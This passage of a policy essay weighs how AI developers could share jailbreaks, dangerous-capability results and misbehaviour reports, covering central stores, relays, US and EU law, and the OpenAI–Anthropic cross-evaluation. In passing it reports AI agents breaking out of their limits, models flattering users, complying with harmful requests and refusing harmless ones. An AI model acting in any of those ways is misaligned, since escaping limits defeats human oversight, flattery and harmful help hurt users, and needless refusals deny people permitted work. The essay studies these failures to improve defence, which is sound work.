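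After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further cases of AI agents breaking out of their limits. CNA reports that they often did so weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered the incidents. A steward made up of the same companies might be no quicker to tell the public. It could even make concealment easier, because a company could claim to have reported an incident responsibly though nobody outside the group would ever hear of it.

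A small panel, including some people who don't work for any member, could decide by majority vote. An affected company could present its case but not vote. Whenever the panel decides to wait, it should set a new review date, since it can still publish later but can't withdraw what it has published. While it waits, people may go on using a product without knowing about its weakness.

The panel also needs outside scrutiny. The steward could publish how many findings it is withholding and how long it has held the oldest one, which would reveal very little to an attacker. A panellist who thought the majority was hiding a serious danger should be able to take the case to a named regulator without breaking the confidentiality agreement, because otherwise they could only stay silent or leak the finding.

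### When the law forces or prevents release

A steward's own rules can't guarantee secrecy, because a court or a public-records request may override them. A steward inside a government would be especially open to such requests.

Some AI laws limit the disclosure of sensitive information that officials hold. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, exempts companies' incident reports from the state's public-records law. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the authorities that apply the Act to keep confidential the trade secrets and other sensitive information they obtain. These protections cover reports held by officials and would not automatically protect a repository run by a private steward.

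The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 applies more broadly, because it also covers sharing between companies. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes several protections that would matter to a steward:

- Companies don't face antitrust liability for sharing information about cyber threats with each other.
- Freedom-of-information laws, federal and local, don't apply to the shared information.
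- A company that shares information doesn't give up its trade secrets or legal privilege.
- Federal agencies may use what they receive only for cybersecurity purposes.

The limit on federal use resembles what critics of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act wanted and didn't get. But the 2015 Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A jailbreak that helps with hacking may well count as an indicator, but it is less clear whether a jailbreak that helps with a chemical weapon would, or a report of a model misbehaving in a test.

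The Act is also close to expiring. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed again earlier in 2026 before further short extensions. Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the Act's protections. Companies could still share during a lapse, but their lawyers would have more reason to advise against it.

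The current extension of the information sharing law ends on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House of Representatives included a 10-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech.

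The House text would also define AI and cover AI tools used for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Those changes seem to concern AI as a defensive tool, so they may not settle whether jailbreak reports are protected. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader began moving a package that could combine the defence bill with government funding, and said that negotiations were continuing and the text might come out that weekend.

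An exemption from public-records requests doesn't necessarily protect a report from disclosure in a lawsuit. Someone harmed by a model could ask a judge to order its developer or the steward to disclose what they knew. Judges can limit who sees sensitive documents, but sharing them with lawyers and expert witnesses would create more opportunities for theft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that developers may avoid recording risks because the records could help prove negligence. The same fear could keep members from sending reports to a steward.

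Deleting payloads on a schedule would leave less for a court to demand, but a steward that expected a lawsuit might have to stop deleting them, because US courts can punish organisations that destroy relevant evidence. It could then hold working jailbreaks for years during the case. The steward should agree with its members in advance where to keep this material, preferably in offline storage with its own encryption key, and which lawyers could open it.

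## Would less centralised sharing be safer?

Developers can warn each other without giving a steward a copy of every payload. Most alternatives to a central repository leave less for a thief to take from any one place, but make it harder to find weaknesses that several companies share.

### Five arrangements

- Full central store: the steward keeps every finding, including the payload.
- Central index: the steward keeps only index entries. Each payload stays with the developer that found it, and other developers ask for it if an entry looks relevant.
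- Relay: a go-between forwards each finding to other developers and deletes its own copy.
- Direct exchange: two developers swap findings or test each other's models, with nobody in between.
- Publication only: each developer publishes what it chooses and shares nothing else.

Suppose five developers each hold 100 live findings, and each finding also affects one other developer's model. The overlaps are spread evenly, so each developer is exposed to 100 weaknesses that somebody else found. One break-in takes everything its victim holds. These numbers are invented, but they show how the arrangements differ:

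| Arrangement | Most payloads one break-in can take | Copies of payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Full central store, which sends payloads only to exposed developers | 500, from the steward | 1,500 |
| Central index | 200, from any developer | 1,000 |
| Relay to exposed developers only | 200, from any developer | 1,000 |
| Relay to everyone | 500, from any developer | 2,500 |
| Direct exchange among all ten pairs, limited to what affects the partner | 200, from any developer | 1,000 |
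| Publication only | 100, from any developer | 500, plus anything published |

A relay passes findings on without keeping them. But if it sends every finding to every developer, it creates more copies than a central store would, and a break-in at any one of five places would expose them all. To reduce that risk, someone has to work out which developers each finding affects, so that the relay can send it only to them.

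The arrangements also differ in how well they help developers fix things:

| Arrangement | When exposed developers can start on a fix | Who can see patterns across developers | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full central store | The same day, if the steward can test their products | The steward | Non-members |
| Central index | When the finder answers their request | The steward, from short descriptions | Non-members, though a steward could safely admit more companies |
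| Relay | The same day | Nobody, unless everyone receives everything | Non-members, and late joiners for older findings |
| Direct exchange | The same day for a partner, perhaps never for others | Each pair, for its own two companies | Companies without a partner |
| Publication only | When they read about the weakness or find it themselves | Anyone, for published findings only | Everyone, for unpublished findings |

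Direct exchange becomes cumbersome as more developers take part. Five developers need ten agreements to cover every pair, and ten developers need 45. If only two of the five have an agreement, one of the ten pairs can compare findings.

### How an index or a relay would work

With an index, a developer that recognises its own problem in an entry has to ask a rival for the prompt. The rival's staff may be asleep or slow to help a competitor. They can also infer from the request that the developer probably has the same weakness. The steward could forward requests without names, and members could promise to answer within a day, but an index would still be slower than a central store in an emergency.

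If a relay's staff can read the findings, they can check that a report makes sense and try its prompt on other companies' products. But an intruder who stayed in the relay's systems for a year could also read every finding as it passed through, much as Mozilla's intruder read new bug reports. If the sender encrypts each finding for its recipients, the intruder gets nothing useful, but the sender has to work out who is exposed, which it could do by trying the prompt on its rivals' public products.

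Both kinds of relay lack a record of who has fixed what, so they can't follow up with a slow developer or warn a company in May that its new model has a weakness reported in January. But they also have no list of unfixed findings for a thief to steal.

Special hardware might let a relay test payloads that its own staff can't read. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe *confidential computing*, in which a processor handles data in an area isolated from the rest of the computer. They discuss it as a way to protect AI models, not findings, and note that no common standards exist yet for proving that different makers' versions work as intended.

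### Why some people want a dedicated organisation

Gekker and colleagues also make a detailed case for a permanent sharing organisation. They drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The organisation would resemble an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the kind of body that banks, energy companies and healthcare providers use to warn each other about threats.

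The main argument for centralising is that a failure found at one company often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. A few developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, and there are hardly any established rules for sharing it. Few people understand both machine learning and cybersecurity, which is a good reason to put some of them in one team that serves everyone. Gekker and colleagues think one body handling reports, analysis and contact with governments could be far more effective than separate projects.

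They add that sharing has to be fast because models change so quickly that a weakness discovered today may be irrelevant within months. This supports a relay at least as well as a store, because a steward gains little by keeping a payload that will soon be useless.

Gekker and colleagues suggest sharing incidents in anonymised or aggregated form, and don't ask for a single store of payloads. They want the sharing system protected as a "high-value asset", because a breach could leave everyone worse off than before. An index run by expert staff would satisfy much of what they propose.

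The same is true of GovAI's September 2026 brief, which recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers have made the fixes they promised. Lessons would then go to the whole industry. The investigations after the Hugging Face attack produced concrete lessons, but they were voluntary and limited in scope, so they left important questions open. Strong investigators with legal powers could examine the preserved records at the developer and circulate only the lessons, without needing a central store of payloads.

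### Why the Frontier Model Forum keeps its circle small

The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing depends on trust. It also thinks that a vague mandate floods some recipients with reports that lack context, while others never get reports they badly need because nobody has the job of receiving them. The Forum's short list of topics is meant to avoid both problems.

A small group also has fewer recipients who could leak, although each member may let many people open what it receives.

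The companies outside the group may run models with the same weaknesses. An attacker whose jailbreak no longer works on a member's model can try it on theirs, and nobody has warned them. A closed exchange could also help the leading labs keep their lead and set the rules for everyone else, if membership became a mark of quality that smaller companies couldn't get. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, made a similar argument about their calls for stricter safety standards, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), an article on a Greek technology news site.

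That concern may soon become more pressing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. It is unclear whether the body would hold dangerous findings.

Competition law could also limit a small group. According to InfoCom, lawyers have warned that coordination among the big labs might count as an illegal restriction of output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's head of global policy thought it unnecessary. The warning applies more naturally to agreements to slow down than to sharing information about jailbreaks.

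### Should anyone pool unfixed weaknesses?

Critics of the EU's reporting rule wanted software makers to fix a flaw before telling government agencies about it. The same approach for AI would keep a finding out of any repository until the problem was fixed, because theft does the most damage before then.

Flawed software usually has one maker, so it is clear when the flaw has been fixed, but a jailbreak may affect three companies. If the finder fixes its own model in a week and then reports the prompt, the steward receives a prompt that still works on the other two companies' models. If the finder has to wait until all three have fixed their models, the other two never hear about the problem they are supposed to fix.

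Developers can therefore apply the critics' rule to storage, but applying it to warnings would lose most of the benefit of sharing. The finder could warn the exposed companies at once, send the steward only an index entry, and keep the payload to itself until the last fix was finished. This would be somewhat slower, because the steward couldn't test other companies' products itself, and the finder might misjudge which companies are exposed and fail to warn one of them.

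### Publishing instead

Publishing a weakness does little harm if attackers already know about it, and secrecy then mainly keeps defenders and customers from learning about it. UK AISI used a public technique to break one model's biological safeguards in ten minutes, and any developer that hadn't heard of that technique was worse informed than its attackers. Publication also reaches companies that no private group would invite.

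It also helps the public judge developers. GovAI notes that people learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI had disclosed six new cases in September. The two counts may use different definitions, and the state still has to prove its claims, but customers were unlikely to learn of the other incidents from the company's announcements.

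Some publication schemes leave out the dangerous parts. On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a call from Paris for independent assessments. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

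The argument for openness is much weaker when attackers don't already know about a weakness. Publishing a universal jailbreak for a model as well defended as Fable 5, or graded transcripts of weapons tests, would give attackers something very few of them could produce themselves. Publication-only sharing also lets each developer decide what to disclose. A developer can stay silent because a finding is dangerous or because it is embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

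### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the best-documented direct exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in June and early July 2025. Each company used the other's API, which lets software send requests to a model, and relaxed some of the filters around its own models to allow the tests. They swapped results before publishing them on 27 August.

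*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI agent played users in thousands of invented conversations with four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's. Some scenarios tested whether a model would help with crimes, and others whether it would flatter a deluded user or undermine human oversight. A Claude model graded the conversations, usually without seeing which model had taken part.

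OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most tests. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users. However, o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

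OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse on jailbreak tests than OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many false answers but made them less useful.

Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better, and the scenarios were deliberately difficult. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that needed the models' private reasoning. Still, the trouble with flattery appeared in both companies' models, which shows that two companies can spot a shared pattern without a steward.

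It is harder to tell whether the exchange made anything safer. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, so the tests mostly confirmed what it knew. GPT-5, which OpenAI released before the results came out, was better at resisting misuse, and OpenAI credited this partly to a new training method. Anthropic reported learning about limitations in its models and improving its testing tools. Neither company's summary attributed a particular fix to the exchange.

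### The agreement that may never have been signed

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a more formal arrangement. Lawyers had worked on a legally binding contract earlier in the year, according to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Each company would have had API access to the other's models to look for weaknesses and hidden risks. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the deal excluded unreleased models and that neither side would have kept the other's data.

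There is no good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the cross-testing agreement. A person who knew about the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had finalised it before the Hugging Face attack in July, and both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and the Indian business newspaper Mint described the negotiations as continuing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), on an investment site, repeated a second-hand claim that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. No report of a signature seems to have followed.

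The ban on keeping data would have reduced the number of copies, because the tester would have deleted the other model's answers after the test. But a tester that wrote a successful jailbreak would still know the prompt, and it is unclear whether the ban would have covered prompts.

Excluding unreleased models would have protected commercial secrets, but it would also have left out the period when testing is most useful. A developer can fix a weakness found before release before it affects any customers. In September, Elon Musk proposed that rival labs should review each other's models before release, which is close to what the draft left out.

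Ehsan suggests several reasons why rivals might avoid such deals. A tester learns where a competitor's model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Those risks seem modest if the tester gets only models that any customer can buy, though relaxed filters would increase them. The legal risk may matter more. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a danger, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. Musk said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". A steward's warnings would create the same kind of record, so sharing directly between two companies doesn't avoid the problem.

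Developers can also use outside testers instead of rivals. ITPro reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, far more than Anthropic would have seen under the reported terms. An evaluator with this access at several developers could notice shared weaknesses without showing one company's payloads to another. But its staff and computers would then hold sensitive material from several companies, making it a small central repository.

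### Does pooling actually help?

The Frontier Model Forum gives no figures for the benefits it claims, and Gekker and colleagues give no measurements to support their description of Information Sharing and Analysis Centers as "proven effective" in several industries. The cybersecurity precedent is therefore weaker support for a repository than advocates suggest. The fall in participation in the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme doesn't settle whether such sharing works, because participation doesn't measure how many attacks the programme prevented.

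The benefits are hard to measure because there is no record of the attacks that sharing prevented. Companies that join a sharing group may also have better security to begin with, so comparing members with non-members could make the group look more useful than it is.

A steward could collect better evidence from its own records. For each finding, it could note whether each recipient had the weakness, whether they already knew about it, and how long they took to fix it. It could then publish only totals, which would give an attacker almost no useful information. A hypothetical report might say that 60 findings led to 25 fixes of weaknesses the recipients hadn't known about, with a median fix time of nine days.

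The steward could test whether its warnings help by sending each minor finding to a random half of the exposed members and telling the rest two weeks later. If both halves fixed the problem at about the same time, the warnings made little difference. The steward shouldn't do this with a weapons jailbreak, so the results might not apply to the findings that matter most.

The clearest sign so far that warnings help is the discovery of similar incidents after news of the Hugging Face attack, which didn't need a steward. In the earlier invented example, a steward's store needed live findings to fall by 29% to break even. Nobody has published data showing whether real sharing comes close to that.

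### What the disagreement turns on

People who disagree about a central store may simply be giving different answers to four questions. They are how quickly developers fix what they learn about, how easily attackers would find it themselves, how far members trust the steward, and how many organisations need the information. The best arrangement also depends on the kind of finding:

| Suppose that... | Jailbreaks | Dangerous-capability results | Misbehaviour reports |
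|---|---|---|---|
| Developers fix weaknesses within days | Full central store, with early deletion | Central index | Full central store |
| Fixes take months | Central index | Central index | Full central store, without sensitive logs |
| Attackers would soon find the same thing | Relay to everyone, then publication | Publication of scores | Publication |
| Attackers probably wouldn't find it | Direct exchange with exposed developers only | Central index, with methods and transcripts left at the developer | Central index for logs of break-ins |
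| Members trust the steward | Full central store | Central index | Full central store |
| Members don't trust the steward | Direct exchange or an encrypted relay | Publication of scores | Publication, without sensitive details |
| A few companies need it | Relay to those companies | Direct exchange of test methods | Full central store |
| Many organisations need it | Central index | Publication of scores | Publication, without sensitive details |

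Fixing jailbreaks quickly makes a central store of them much safer, but quick fixes do little to reduce the risk of storing dangerous-capability results, because developers can't patch an elicitation method. Other developers can also learn most of what they need from a score and a rough description of the test, so even a trustworthy steward has little reason to hold the transcripts.

Ordinary misbehaviour reports are the best candidates for full central storage, because learning much from them requires comparing many, and a leak would rarely help an attacker. The main obstacle is trust, since companies may not send them for fear of regulators and lawsuits.

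The answers can also conflict. A universal jailbreak for a very well-defended model might be hard for attackers to find but easy for developers to fix. Relaying it to every developer would speed up the fix, while telling only the exposed developers would make a leak less likely. The decision then depends on whether anyone can quickly identify the exposed developers. If the finder can test its rivals' products in an afternoon, telling only the developers whose products fail would delay the fix very little.

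Mixing arrangements requires someone to judge each finding when it arrives, and that person will sometimes be wrong, as F5's engineers were about their flaw. When the danger is unclear, it would be safer to begin with an index entry. The developer can send the payload to the steward later if others need it, but once it has gone out, nobody can be certain of getting every copy back.
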